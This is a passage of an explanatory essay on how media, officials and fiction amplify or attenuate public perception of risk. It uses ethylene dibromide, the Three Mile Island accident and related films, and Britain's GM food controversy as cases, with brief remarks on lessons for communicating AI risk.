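# How Popular Narratives Amplify or Attenuate Public Perception of AI Risk

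## What social amplification of risk means

Public perception of AI risk is what people believe about how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause harm, how bad the harm would be and whether anyone can prevent it. Most people cannot check these beliefs against their own experience. They learn about the dangers from films, novels, news reports, online posts and the warnings of scientists, company leaders and celebrities, any of which can raise or lower concern. Researchers encountered the same situation with nuclear power, food chemicals and vaccines before AI became a public issue. Many of them use the social amplification of risk framework, which explains how social processes strengthen or weaken the public response to a hazard.

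*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) introduced the framework. In it, amplifying a risk means strengthening the public response to it, and attenuating a risk means weakening that response. Neither word implies that the response is mistaken.

### The puzzle

Risk analysts usually multiply the probability of a harm by its size. By that measure, a hazard that kills one person every year is as serious as one that kills a thousand people once in a thousand years. When people judge a risk, they also consider whether they chose it, whether they can influence it, how familiar it is and whether it could end in catastrophe.

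As a result, the public can be more or less concerned about a risk than experts are. Some events that experts rate as minor provoke strong concern and heavy economic losses. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant probably killed nobody, yet it led to large losses across the nuclear industry. The public also shows little interest in some serious, well-documented hazards. Kasperson and colleagues name indoor radon (a natural radioactive gas that collects in houses), smoking, driving without seat belts, and aflatoxins (carcinogens found in peanut butter). They regard some attenuation as indispensable because nobody could attend to every risk they face each day, but it is harmful when people underestimate a real danger and take no precautions.

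Psychologists had already explained public perceptions of risk by how individuals think, anthropologists by culture, and researchers of technological controversies by the interests of the opposing groups. Each school tended to treat its explanation as refuting the others. Kasperson and colleagues thought each explained a different part of one process, and they built the social amplification framework to combine these explanations.

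### From event to response

The process starts with a risk event, an occurrence that shows a hazard and sets off messages about it. Examples include an accident, a report of exposure or the discovery of a polluted well. The messages are called risk signals. *The social amplification and attenuation of COVID-19 risk perception*, a study of Twitter posts about masks, defines them as messages that affect how serious or manageable people think a hazard is.

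A signal can have four kinds of meaning, which the 1988 paper illustrates with air pollution. The factual meaning is the content and its source, such as an environmental agency's measurement of how many milligrams a plant emits each day. The inferential meaning is the conclusion, such as that the emission threatens health. The value-related meaning is a judgement against a standard, such as a legal limit. The symbolic meaning is the images that words like "big business" call up. Kasperson and colleagues suspect that adding or deleting symbols may be the most powerful single way to amplify or attenuate a message. The sender also matters. A group of Nobel laureates can win attention and belief where a press release from the nuclear industry would not.

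The word "amplification" comes from communications theory, in which a transmitter receives a signal, strengthens some parts, drops others and sends on a new version. In the framework, amplification stations play the transmitter's role. These are the scientists who assess a risk, the institutions that manage it, public agencies, the news media, activist organisations, opinion leaders, and networks of friends and colleagues. Individuals are stations too, because they interpret the signals they hear and pass them on.

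Amplification happens in two stages. In the first, information about a hazard spreads, and the response is affected by how much information there is, how much people dispute it, how dramatic it is, and its symbolic associations. Repeated stories can affect the response even if they are inaccurate, because they draw attention to one hazard and away from others. Dispute among experts makes people doubt that anyone understands the danger. Reassurance may not undo these effects. Kasperson and colleagues cite the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them.

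In the second stage, society responds. People judge what they have heard using mental shortcuts and their own values, political or social groups take up the issue, and positions then harden. Places and products can acquire a stigma that makes people avoid them. People also consider what an event suggests about future risks, which is called its signal value. A train wreck may kill many people and cause little wider disturbance because trains are familiar. A small accident in a genetics laboratory may cause alarm if people take it as evidence that the technology is not under control.

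The authors hypothesise seven steps across the two stages. A person or group filters the signals, decodes them, draws inferences from them, attaches values to them, interprets them with peers, forms an intention to tolerate the risk or act against it, and finally acts.

These actions produce secondary impacts such as lost sales, falling property prices, protest, new regulation, higher insurance costs, and distrust of institutions. These impacts can spread well beyond the original event. When Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French cheesemakers at first celebrated, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese, from all producers, fell by over 25 percent. Impacts can also change the hazard itself. For instance, protesters who block a road can raise the chance of an accident with the dangerous cargo they oppose.

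### The case of ethylene dibromide

Kasperson and colleagues cite the chemical ethylene dibromide (EDB) to show how early amplification can begin. Later accounts make it possible to follow the case through every stage. American farmers and millers used EDB to kill pests in soil, fruit and stored grain. Refiners used far more of it in leaded gasoline, to clear lead deposits from engines.

For years the public response to ethylene dibromide (EDB) was weak. By 1973 several studies had found that it caused cancer in laboratory animals, and in 1977 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave notice that it might restrict the chemical, as Simpson (1984) told Congress in *Ethylene Dibromide*. The Congressional Research Service's *Ethylene Dibromide (EDB)* (1985), a pack that reprints articles from *Science*, explains why little followed. The EPA had planned to finish its review in 43 weeks,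 but manufacturers and users disputed the findings at every step, and after three years the agency had completed only the opening phase. A senior Reagan administration official then cut the staff for such reviews from 128 to about 20.

The risk events that drew public attention to EDB came from outside Washington. In 1982 and 1983 officials found EDB in groundwater in four states, and Florida began testing food. By December 20, 1983, Florida had prohibited the sale of grain products with more than one part per billion, the smallest amount its tests could detect. It pulled 76 products, including well-known brands of baking mix. On February 3, 1984, the EPA suspended the use of EDB on grain and recommended limits of 30 parts per billion in ready-to-eat food and 150 in flour and mixes.

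By then the EPA, one of the stations, had already filtered the signal. Kasperson and colleagues report that intense public concern about food and groundwater led the agency to concentrate on those two routes of exposure, although it was well aware that leaded gasoline put significant amounts of EDB into the air. Journalists, politicians and the public therefore heard from the start about tainted food and water but not about the air. The omission could have been large, since Simpson reports that about 230 million pounds of EDB a year went into gasoline, against 20 million into pesticides. He also records the EPA's defence that exposure from gasoline was insignificant compared with exposure from farming. New York State disagreed, and its own assessment, which included the air, was significantly higher.

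Greenberg (2011), in *Pulling EDB-contaminated foods off supermarket shelves*, gives numbers that help to settle how much the filtering hid. Greenberg, a chemist, sat on the panel that advised New Jersey. It estimated extra cancer deaths per million people over a lifetime, comparing food at different levels of contamination with ordinary air:

| EDB in ready-to-eat food | Deaths per million from food | Deaths per million from air |
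|---|---|---|
| 1 part per billion | 6 | 80 |
| 5 parts per billion | 33 | 80 |
| 30 parts per billion (federal limit) | 190 | 80 |

Food at the federal limit was thus the larger danger. But a survey of 23 commercial breads found an average of 0.88 parts per billion, and 12 cold cereals had no detectable EDB. If those samples were typical, people who ate mostly such food faced a greater risk from the EDB they breathed than from the EDB they ate. These estimates are rough, because some imported fruit contained far more and little was known in 1984 about how the risks of inhaled and swallowed EDB compare. Even so, they make it hard to justify leaving inhaled EDB out of public accounts of the risk.

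A single recall notice shows all four kinds of meaning. The fact and its source, according to Time's *EDB recalls leave food manufacturers fretful and watchful*, were that New Jersey health officials found 470 parts per billion of EDB in a box of devil's food cake mix. The inference was that the chemical caused cancer, and the value judgement was that the amount was roughly three times the recommended federal limit. The cake mix was also a symbol, since it suggests home and children. Word choice added further meaning. A report by the Congressional Research Service (1984) used "contaminated" for food above the EPA's guidelines and "tainted" for food below them, so even food within the guidelines was described with an alarming word.

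Governor Thomas Kean ordered the lot off the shelves and asked people to return any boxes they had at home. A shopper who did so would have gone through all seven steps. She would have noticed the report among the day's other news, worked out what 470 parts per billion meant, and inferred from cancer in rats that the food in her kitchen was dangerous. She would then have judged that a carcinogen has no place in food, talked it over with her family, decided to return the box, and taken it back to the store.

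The agencies and the press amplified or attenuated the perceived risk throughout. Time's *The EPA announces and proposes but is haunted by the past* introduced EDB as "October's celebrity poison", while the EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, complained of a national quest for the "chemical of the month". Powell (1996), in *The 1983-84 Suspensions of EDB Under FIFRA and the 1989 Asbestos Ban*, concludes that the EPA had no credibility on EDB because a senior official had earlier manipulated the scientific data to ease regulation. Sharlin (1986), in *EDB*, compared the agency's statements with television and newspaper coverage and found that regulators and individuals wanted different kinds of information, which also made it harder for the EPA to reassure the public.

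The secondary impacts extended well beyond baked goods. Florida stopped shipping fumigated citrus to California, which threatened Florida growers with losses in the millions. Two years earlier, when California had to fumigate fruit against the Mediterranean fruit fly, its officials had cut the workplace limit for EDB vapour from 20,000 parts per billion to 130, and dockworkers had refused to load fumigated fruit bound for Japan. The recalled food also carried a stigma. Greenberg thinks one could readily argue that malnutrition was a far greater danger than EDB, but he believes politics would almost certainly have ruled out giving the food to hungry people.

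The response also changed the physical risk. EDB disappeared from the food supply within two or three years, but methyl bromide, its first replacement, turned out to damage the ozone layer. The new rules did not protect people who breathed EDB from leaded gasoline at gas stations, and on-road vehicles kept burning that gasoline until 1996.

Some observers thought the whole reaction absurd. The Cato Institute's *EDB and the Marigold Option* puts the danger of taking up jogging at nearly twice the EPA's own estimate of the risk from EDB. It also criticizes the EPA for extrapolating from animals across a 250,000-fold range of doses when studies of exposed workers were available. Simpson considered the human studies too small to settle the cancer risk, which weakens the essay's main argument, but the animal extrapolation was uncertain, as Greenberg also concedes.

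### What makes a hazard alarming

The framework describes how concern spreads, but it does not fully explain why concern spreads about one hazard and not another. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) supplies much of the missing explanation. It draws on studies in which people rated hazards for overall risk and then for particular traits. In one study of thirty hazards and nine traits, lay people's judgements of risk closely followed how much dread a hazard inspired and how likely a mishap was to be fatal. Experts' judgements did not follow any of the nine traits.

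Slovic found that the traits of hazards cluster into two groups. One group links dread with lack of control, catastrophic potential and fatal consequences. The other links unfamiliarity with harm that is new, invisible or slow to appear. Involuntary exposure also makes a hazard more alarming. Dread most strongly increases perceived risk and the desire for strict regulation.

This fits seat belts well, because the driver chooses the trip, controls the car and has made the journey many times. Radon is harder to explain. It is invisible, harms people slowly and is not a risk they choose, so on several of Slovic's traits it should frighten them. But it comes from the ground, so there is nobody to blame, and Kasperson and colleagues note that the indirect effects of a risk event often depend on whether people can assign blame. Breathing EDB was no more voluntary than eating it, so the traits alone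 cannot explain why the alarm was about EDB in food, which was the exposure people had heard about.

Peter Sandman, who taught at Rutgers University and then became a risk-communication consultant, summed up the same division between experts and the public as "Risk = Hazard + Outrage". *Peter Sandman and risk communication* (2011) quotes him as saying he coined the slogan in the mid-1980s. Hazard is the technical side of a risk, and outrage is everything else about it that upsets people. Sandman lists twelve main components of outrage. When hazard is low and outrage is high, he says, the public will be concerned and the experts apathetic.

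Sandman uses the formula as a practical tool, mainly to choose how to communicate about a risk, and its terms have no units. The task is to reassure people when outrage is high but the hazard is small, to warn them when the hazard is serious but outrage is low, and to help them cope when both are high. In AIHA's *Risk = Hazard + Outrage*, a profile from an association of workplace-health specialists, he says that there is sometimes too little outrage, and that he then helps clients arouse more. The weakness of this approach is that someone must know how large the hazard is before deciding whether to reassure or warn, and experts disagreed about how dangerous EDB was.

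### Social media and the question of "true" risk

The 1988 list of stations was based on communication through newspapers, broadcasters and conversation. Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022), in *The social amplification of risk framework*, added social media platforms and counted influencers among the opinion leaders. Ripples that once took days to spread can now reach a worldwide audience in minutes. Platforms also blur the line between sender and receiver, since any user can broadcast, and their algorithms promote some material and hide the rest. Kasperson, Webler and colleagues wonder whether amplification partly determined by a platform's engineers should still be called "social".

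In a study of how social amplification works, Moussaïd and colleagues had people pass information about a risk along chains of ten, and the messages grew shorter and less accurate along the way. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe the same experiment as a case of amplification. Hopfer and colleagues found that social media can amplify a risk for one audience while attenuating it for another. An average measure of public perception could therefore hide both effects.

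The 2022 paper explicitly offers a framework rather than a theory. It organises evidence about past cases, and critics doubt that anyone could test it or use it to predict which hazard will cause alarm next. *Social amplification of risk*, an early analysis of 128 hazard events, provides some systematic support. It concluded that social processes substantially affected the kind and size of the impacts, in ways that varied regularly with the characteristics of the hazards. But when Cantor and colleagues applied the framework to the American opioid crisis, they found that they could not use it to determine whether society's response had been appropriate.

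In 1988, Kasperson and colleagues rejected any division between a "true" risk that experts measure and a "distorted" one that society produces. They argued that the flow of information and the public response help determine how large a risk is. Critics doubt that the framework consistently avoids this division. Still, the pesticide EDB illustrates why expert estimates are hard to use as a fixed reference point. In 1980 the EPA estimated that EDB in an average diet added a cancer risk of 3 in 10,000, and by 1983 its estimate was about ten times higher.

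## Nuclear power: accidents, films and public opinion

Pollsters had been asking Americans about nuclear power for years when a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down on March 28, 1979. Their surveys show how far the accident moved opinion and how long the change lasted. They also help test the popular account that the accident and a Hollywood thriller released twelve days earlier together ended nuclear plant construction in the United States.

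### The accident and the messages about it

At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor's core melted. The containment building held nearly all the radioactive material. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimated that the two million people in the area received an average extra dose of about one millirem, less than a chest X-ray delivers. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that an independent review found no convincing evidence that cancer had increased nearby in the following six years.

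Officials contradicted one another about the danger. Metropolitan Edison, the utility that ran the plant, first reported that it had found no radiation outside it. Two days later, NRC staff misinterpreted a reading taken directly above a vent and recommended an evacuation, but their chairman changed this to advice to stay indoors. Governor Richard Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. Over the weekend, the NRC warned that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode, a warning based on an error about the bubble's chemistry.

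The governor's advice applied to a few thousand people, but WHYY's *Three Mile Island accident was eerily foreshadowed by a Hollywood blockbuster* reports that more than 140,000 left. The Los Angeles Times judged that they were probably at greater risk on the road than at home. In the framework's terms, the utility and the regulator were amplification stations that strengthened the signal partly by disagreeing about it.

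The accident also led the public to distrust the utility. Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a review of more than forty polls, found that majorities consistently accused Metropolitan Edison of concealing the danger. In three early national polls, between 50 and 75 percent of respondents rejected the idea that the accident was a freak occurrence. The accident therefore had high signal value, meaning that people took it as a warning about other reactors.

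In *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani traced how American media had framed nuclear power since 1945, meaning which aspects of it they emphasized and which they played down. For about two decades the dominant frame was technological progress. *Three Mile Island and the Ultimate Indivisibility of the Atom* explains that this frame depended on a contrast with the bomb. The "peaceful atom" stood for construction and plenty, and it soothed fears of nuclear weapons. When fuel melted in the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, the national press paid little attention.

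By 1979 critics of the industry had supplied other frames. Big Think's *Going Nuclear* identifies two that prevailed in coverage of Three Mile Island. In the "public accountability" frame, the fault lies with companies that nobody holds accountable, and in the "runaway technology" frame, people have built something they cannot control. Time put the plant on its cover with the headline "Nuclear Nightmare". The comparison with Fermi is imperfect because that accident was smaller and nobody evacuated, but it suggests that an accident causes more alarm when journalists already have an alarming way to explain it.

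The accident had large secondary impacts. Kasperson and colleagues write that it devastated the utility, reduced the operation of reactors worldwide and may have raised concern about chemical plants and genetic engineering. The plant's undamaged reactor stayed shut until 1985. The largest changes were in regulation. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* describes stricter inspections, new training standards for operators and an overhaul of licensing between 1979 and 1985.

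### What the film added

*The China Syndrome* opened on March 16, 1979. Jane Fonda plays a television reporter who witnesses a near-meltdown at a California plant. An expert tells her that an explosion could make "an area the size of the state of Pennsylvania" permanently uninhabitable. Columbia Pictures withdrew the film from some theatres after the Three Mile Island accident to avoid being accused of profiting from it, but WHYY reports that the film earned more than $51 million.

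The writer Stephen Dubner called the coincidence a "solar eclipse of bad publicity", and On the Media's *Yes Nukes* repeated the phrase. The film gave audiences a picture of a meltdown shortly before the accident. It is harder to establish how much the film added to their alarm, because the accident followed so soon that surveys could hardly measure the film's effect alone.

Protest is a poor guide to the influence of *The China Syndrome*, because the anti-nuclear movement predated the film. War Resisters League's *Classic Revisited* notes that police had arrested more than 1,400 people at the site of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire by 1977. The movement grew very quickly in 1979, and 65,000 people rallied in Washington that May, but the League, a pacifist group sympathetic to the protesters, credits the Three Mile Island accident much more than the film.

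Some polls allow a rough test of the combined effect of the film and the accident. In October 1978, the pollster Louis Harris found that Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their own community by 56 percent to 35, a sharp reversal of his earlier findings. CBS News and the New York Times repeated the question shortly after the accident and found virtually no change. Harris also asked how safe nuclear plants were. Between October 1978 and the week after the accident, the share who answered "not so safe" rose by only two points, to 30 percent, while the share who called the plants very or somewhat safe rose from 64 to 67 percent. Both comparisons span the film's release as well as the accident, so although the film may have frightened viewers, it did not persuade many people that reactors were more dangerous than they had thought.

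*Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives more weight to the earlier media environment. It recommends that people who want AI regulation shape that environment before any serious AI accident, perhaps with realistic fiction. The history of frames gives this idea some support, but the polls give it less, since public opinion on local plants had already turned against them before the film came out.

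### How opinion moved

Support for building more plants fell sharply. In the Harris poll, supporters' lead over opponents dropped from 26 points before the accident to one point shortly afterwards. It recovered to 19 points by August as the story left the headlines. The lead disappeared in the autumn, around the time a presidential commission published its report on the accident, and in two polls more people opposed new plants than favoured them. By January 1980 the lead was back to 12 points, so about half the loss had been recovered in nine months.

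This pattern fits a claim quoted in the Los Angeles Times that opposition to risky technologies rises and falls with the volume of reporting. The autumn dip is the best evidence for it here, because the commission's report brought the accident back into the news without a new accident. But opposition had also been growing in the months before March 1979, when there was no comparable story.

People disagreed about what the accident meant, which may explain why it did not change opinion more. Some thought the plant's safety systems had worked and nobody was hurt, while others thought only luck had prevented a catastrophe. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* cites a Cambridge Reports poll in which 42 percent said the accident made them less inclined to support nuclear power and another 42 percent said it had not affected their opinion.

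Polls over a longer period look worse for the industry. The sociologist Eugene Rosa, who had compiled three decades of polls with Riley Dunlap in 1994, later summarised the longest series in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*. He reported that a large majority supported nuclear power before Three Mile Island and that the public was ambivalent after it. The much deadlier explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, then produced firm majority opposition. In March 1999, 60 percent opposed building more plants and 26 percent favoured it.

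*Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, by Bisconti Research, a polling firm with ties to the nuclear industry, gives a different account of the same years. It reports that favourable views dipped slightly after Chernobyl and were higher by the autumn. The accounts may differ partly because the polls asked different questions. A person can accept existing plants and reject new ones, and Resources for the Future found that opposition in the 1979 polls could shift by 40 points depending on how much assurance about safety the question contained. A single figure for "support for nuclear power" therefore means little without earlier results from the same question.

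### Did the accident end reactor building?

Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors four years before Three Mile Island. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* gives the yearly figures:

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 |
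| 1979 | 0 | 6 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 |

From 1975 to 1978, utilities ordered 13 reactors and cancelled 37. Of the 124 cancellations up to 2003, 53 came before 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident.

Utilities were already cutting back on nuclear power before the Three Mile Island accident, mainly for financial reasons. In the second half of 1974 they deferred about half of their nuclear projects because their finances were worsening and they expected to sell less electricity, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, an analysis by Koomey and Nathan Hultman, gives further reasons. Demand for electricity had grown by about 7 percent a year until the oil shock of 1973, then slowed to around 3 percent. Utilities that normally kept 15 to 20 percent spare capacity had 35 percent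 by 1975. Interest rates peaked at about 20 percent around the time of the accident, which was ruinous for plants that took many years to build. Builders had also started some reactors with as little as a tenth of the design complete.

Koomey accepts that the accident raised costs, delayed plants already under construction and permanently damaged the industry's credibility. He doubts that utilities would have placed many new orders even without it. France, Germany and Britain also had rising costs and delays, without a comparable accident.

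Poberejsky and Gex (2024) take the opposite view in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*. They argue that the accident halted the growth of the American reactor fleet, and estimate that displacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths. The federal figures do not fit a sudden halt, because utilities kept finishing reactors and the number in operation rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to a peak of 112 in 1990. A weaker version of the argument is that the accident prevented orders from recovering in the 1980s, but with so much spare capacity, utilities had little reason to order new plants.

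Jersey Central Power & Light's Forked River reactor was already in trouble before the Three Mile Island accident contributed to its cancellation. The company stopped work in 1974 because of financial cutbacks and protests, and later resumed. It abandoned the plant in 1980, when it was 5.6 percent complete. Power Magazine attributes the decision to financial problems stemming from the accident and doubt about whether the NRC would grant a licence.

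### A catastrophe on television

*The Day After* is a better test of the effect of a story alone, because no nuclear attack followed it. The television network ABC broadcast the film on November 20, 1983, to about 100 million Americans. It shows a nuclear war through the lives of people in and around Kansas City and Lawrence, Kansas, and follows the survivors as they sicken from radiation.

ABC had publicised the film for months, so researchers had time to question people before and after the broadcast. The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman did so, as did the psychologists Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak. Broadly, the researchers found more change in how much viewers thought about nuclear war, and how they pictured its aftermath, than in the arms policies they favoured. Even these changes are hard to attribute to the film alone, because people chose whether to watch,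 and those who did were also exposed to the surrounding news coverage and to ABC's panel discussion straight afterwards, whose guests included Henry Kissinger and Carl Sagan.

Many Americans had also already made up their minds. In June 1982 about a million people had marched in New York for a freeze on nuclear weapons, and voters in several states had approved freeze proposals that November. These people would have learned little from a film showing that nuclear war is horrifying.

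*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how to communicate about AI risk, nevertheless describes the film as a success that affected both opinion and policy. It cites Schofield and Pavelchak's 1989 study and suggests that the film worked because the memory of Hiroshima and of bombed European cities made its subject real to viewers. That could explain why audiences found the film believable, but it does not show that their opinions on policy changed.

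The case for an effect on policy depends largely on one viewer, President Ronald Reagan. He saw the film at Camp David in October 1983 and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". In the same entry he concluded that the country must have a deterrent and ensure there was never a nuclear war, which was already his position. Days after the broadcast, the United States began to deploy new nuclear missiles in West Germany, as planned. Reagan did sign a treaty in 1987 that eliminated those missiles, but by then Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in Moscow and changed the negotiations. The film may have affected Reagan's mood, and historians can reasonably argue about how much that mattered, but the record does not support a claim that 100 million viewers pushed him into arms control.

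### Fukushima and the recovery of support

Public reaction to the Three Mile Island accident varied by country. Resources for the Future's *The Accident Heard Around the World* compared polls taken before and after it. Opposition to nuclear power rose considerably in Canada and Sweden and hardly changed in Japan and West Germany. In France, where opposition had been declining since 1977, it continued to fall, if anything, although 76 percent of the French called the accident serious or catastrophic.

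Governments diverged in a similar way after March 11, 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and three reactors melted down. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government, which had extended the working lives of Germany's reactors only the year before, shut the oldest ones within days and decided to close the rest by 2022. Switzerland also chose to phase out nuclear power, while China, India, Finland and Britain continued to build or plan reactors. Japan shut all its reactors and began to restart them in 2015.

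The differences depended less on the accident than on each country's politics. Rosa had noted a decade earlier that Germany was considering a phase-out, and its Green party was strong enough to win the state election in Baden-Württemberg two weeks after the disaster. In countries that wanted more electricity and had no comparable movement, the same pictures from Japan led mostly to safety reviews. Even Chernobyl had not stopped construction worldwide. Capacity kept rising afterwards, though more slowly (GZERO Media, 2026).

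In the United States, the largest recent fall in support came years after Fukushima. In 2015, Gallup found that 51 percent of Americans favoured nuclear energy and 43 percent opposed it. A year later 54 percent were opposed, the first majority against it since Gallup began asking in 1994, as Common Dreams (2016) reported. Republican support dropped from 68 to 53 percent in that year. No accident explains the fall, and Gallup's analysts pointed instead to cheap gasoline, which made new sources of energy seem less necessary.

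Support then recovered. Bisconti (2022), in *Record High Public Support for Nuclear Energy*, found the largest majorities in a series that began in 1983, and linked them to climate change and worry about energy supplies. Pollsters independent of the industry found the same trend. Gallup put support at 61 percent in 2025, one point below its record. The Pew Research Center found that 59 percent favoured more plants that year, up from 43 percent in 2020.

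The effects of the 1979 accident lasted for very different lengths of time. The swing against new plants halved within nine months, while the stricter rules are still part of how the NRC regulates reactors. The name also continued to alarm people. Rosa reports that participants in psychological studies still mentioned Three Mile Island unprompted some twenty years later. Researchers have found no effect of the two films as lasting as the new rules, and any effect of *The China Syndrome* is impossible to separate from that of the accident. In 2024 the owner of Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor, which had closed in 2019 because it was losing money, announced that it would reopen the plant to sell electricity to Microsoft and rename it the Crane Clean Energy Center.

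## Genetically modified crops: alarm without an accident

Breeders make a genetically modified (GM) crop by altering its DNA in a laboratory, often by inserting a gene from another species. People have eaten food made with this technology since the early 1990s, and nobody has confirmed an injury to a consumer. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reported in 2002 that it had found no evidence of harm to people. Gilland (2002) complained in *GM food* that the press covered the report under headlines such as "Fears for babies from GM milk". By then the public in Britain and much of Europe saw GM food as a major risk, while Americans ate it in large quantities with little protest. Because no accident like Three Mile Island explains the alarm, the case is a good test of how far messages alone can amplify a risk.

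### The signals, 1992 to 1999

The label "Frankenfood" came before the alarm over GM crops. Paul Lewis, an English professor at Boston College, used it in a 1992 letter to the New York Times criticising the US Food and Drug Administration for exempting GM crops from case-by-case review. The word recalls a scientist who loses control of his creation, but contains no information about a hazard.

For several years the label did little damage in Britain. *The 'Great GM Food Debate'* (Durant and Lindsey, 2000), a study for Parliament's science office, reports that British newspapers had been fairly positive about biotechnology since 1973. Two supermarket chains introduced GM tomato paste in 1995 and 1996, and shoppers accepted it. The food columnist Nettleton (1999) recalled that the labelled paste sold briskly at Sainsbury's.

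In March 1996 the British health minister, Stephen Dorrell, announced that doctors had identified a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder. The most likely source was beef from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". Ministers had spent years assuring the public that British beef was safe. BSE had nothing to do with genetic modification, but it made official reassurance about any food harder to believe.

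That autumn, North American exporters began shipping soya and maize to Europe with GM and conventional crops mixed together. Shoppers had been able to choose or avoid labelled GM products, but most would soon be eating unlabelled GM ingredients. The food had not changed, but the new shipping practice made exposure to it involuntary, which is one of the traits Slovic linked to public alarm.

Opposition grew through 1998. The frozen-food retailer Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-label products in April, and in June the Prince of Wales called for a public debate on whether Britain should grow GM crops. In August Arpad Pusztai, a scientist at the Rowett Institute in Scotland, said on television that GM potatoes had damaged the immune systems of rats. The potatoes were experimental and not on sale. Pusztai had not published his results, and the institute suspended him.

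In February 1999 the opposition leader, William Hague, called for a halt to "Frankenstein foods", which made GM food a party-political issue for the first time. Within days the Daily Mail and the Independent on Sunday launched campaigns against GM food. On February 12 the Guardian printed a letter, arranged by an environmental organisation, in which about twenty scientists supported Pusztai. GM food then led the national news for more than a week. Greenpeace dumped four tonnes of GM soya outside the prime minister's residence. When Tony Blair said he ate GM food himself, the Mirror called him "The Prime Monster", while the Daily Telegraph reported he had given the food his blessing.

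Durant and Lindsey analysed coverage of GM food in eleven newspapers from January to June 1999. Before February, about a third of the articles in the campaigning papers were commentary, compared with none in the others. Political correspondents wrote the largest share of the news stories, and science and technology reporters never wrote more than 15 percent. Mentions of BSE were most common at the start, when they appeared in a quarter of the articles.

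Durant and Lindsey conclude that the letter about Pusztai triggered the storm but did not cause it, and that another event might have triggered it just as well. In their account, editors saw that government policy had moved away from public opinion and took up a cause their readers already favoured. The Mail and the Express, competing for circulation, tried to outdo each other. The newspapers were therefore responding to public concern as well as adding to it, which makes it hard to say how much of the concern they created.

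Food companies quickly withdrew from GM foods. Sainsbury's, which had sold the tomato paste successfully, announced that it would stop selling them. *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018) adds that the public saw the companies behind the technology as secretive and aggressive. These companies thought of their work as humanitarian, so the hostility largely surprised them.

The European Union (EU) stopped approving new GM crops in late 1998. No law imposed this de facto moratorium. In June 1999, several governments declared that they would block new approvals until the EU tightened its rules, and approvals did not resume until 2004. The halt began before the British press campaigns, so they cannot have started it, although the uproar made it harder to end.

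The effects also reached North America. In May 2004 the seed company Monsanto dropped its plans for GM wheat. Many American and Canadian farmers had feared that they could not sell it in Europe and Japan, according to RAND's *Perceptions of Food That Are an Ocean Apart* (2004).

### Why Americans reacted less

*More than a Food Fight*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reported that by about 2000 American farmers were growing more than half of their soybeans and over 70 percent of their cotton from GM seed. The United States had alarming signals too. Americans coined the word "Frankenfood", and in 1999 the press widely reported that pollen from GM corn could kill monarch butterfly caterpillars, but American retailers made no comparable retreat.

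In a paper summarised by the trade publication Just Food, Diahanna Lynch and David Vogel point to differences in politics and industry. The BSE scandal opened a "political window" for opponents of new food technology in Europe, and the United States had no equivalent scandal. American biotechnology companies also employed about 153,000 people in the late 1990s, compared with 39,000 in the EU, so American politicians had more reason to protect them.

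It is less clear that the American and European publics held very different opinions. *Seeds, food and trade wars*, a comparison of polls from both places, finds some differences but attributes the trade dispute over GM food mainly to interest groups. In a Pew Research Center poll of twenty countries in 2019 and 2020, 38 percent of Americans thought GM food was unsafe and 27 percent thought it was safe. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how people perceive risk, argues that such polls are not valid in the United States because ordinary Americans eat GM food without having an opinion about it. On either reading, Europe differed from America in having newspapers, politicians and retailers ready to act on people's unease.

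### A direct test of the framework

Researchers seldom know what people thought before an alarm, because nobody can predict the next one. *The media and genetically modified foods* (Frewer, Miles and Marsh, 2002), however, compares British attitudes to GM food before, during and after the surge of reporting in the spring of 1999.

Perceived risk rose and fell with the amount of reporting, as the framework predicts. Perceived benefits also fell but did not recover, and the researchers describe this loss as apparently permanent. Trust in the institutions responsible for protecting the public did not change. Frewer and colleagues conclude that the framework is useful for beginning to explain how a risk event affects perceptions, particularly when people learn of a new hazard during a crisis.

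The study unavoidably lacked an unexposed comparison group, because the whole country was exposed to the controversy. Members of Parliament, campaigners and supermarkets were also acting in the same weeks, and the study cannot separate their influence from that of the newspapers. "Permanently" here can only mean until the researchers stopped measuring.

Still, the results show that an episode can have lasting effects even after perceived risk falls. A pollster who asked only about risk would have concluded that opinion had returned to normal. The finding on trust is more surprising, because distrust of institutions is one of the usual secondary impacts. One possible explanation is that BSE had already reduced trust. A poll around the beginning of February 1999, before the story peaked, found that most people did not trust ministers to make the right decisions on food safety.

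### Trust, prior attitudes and missing benefits

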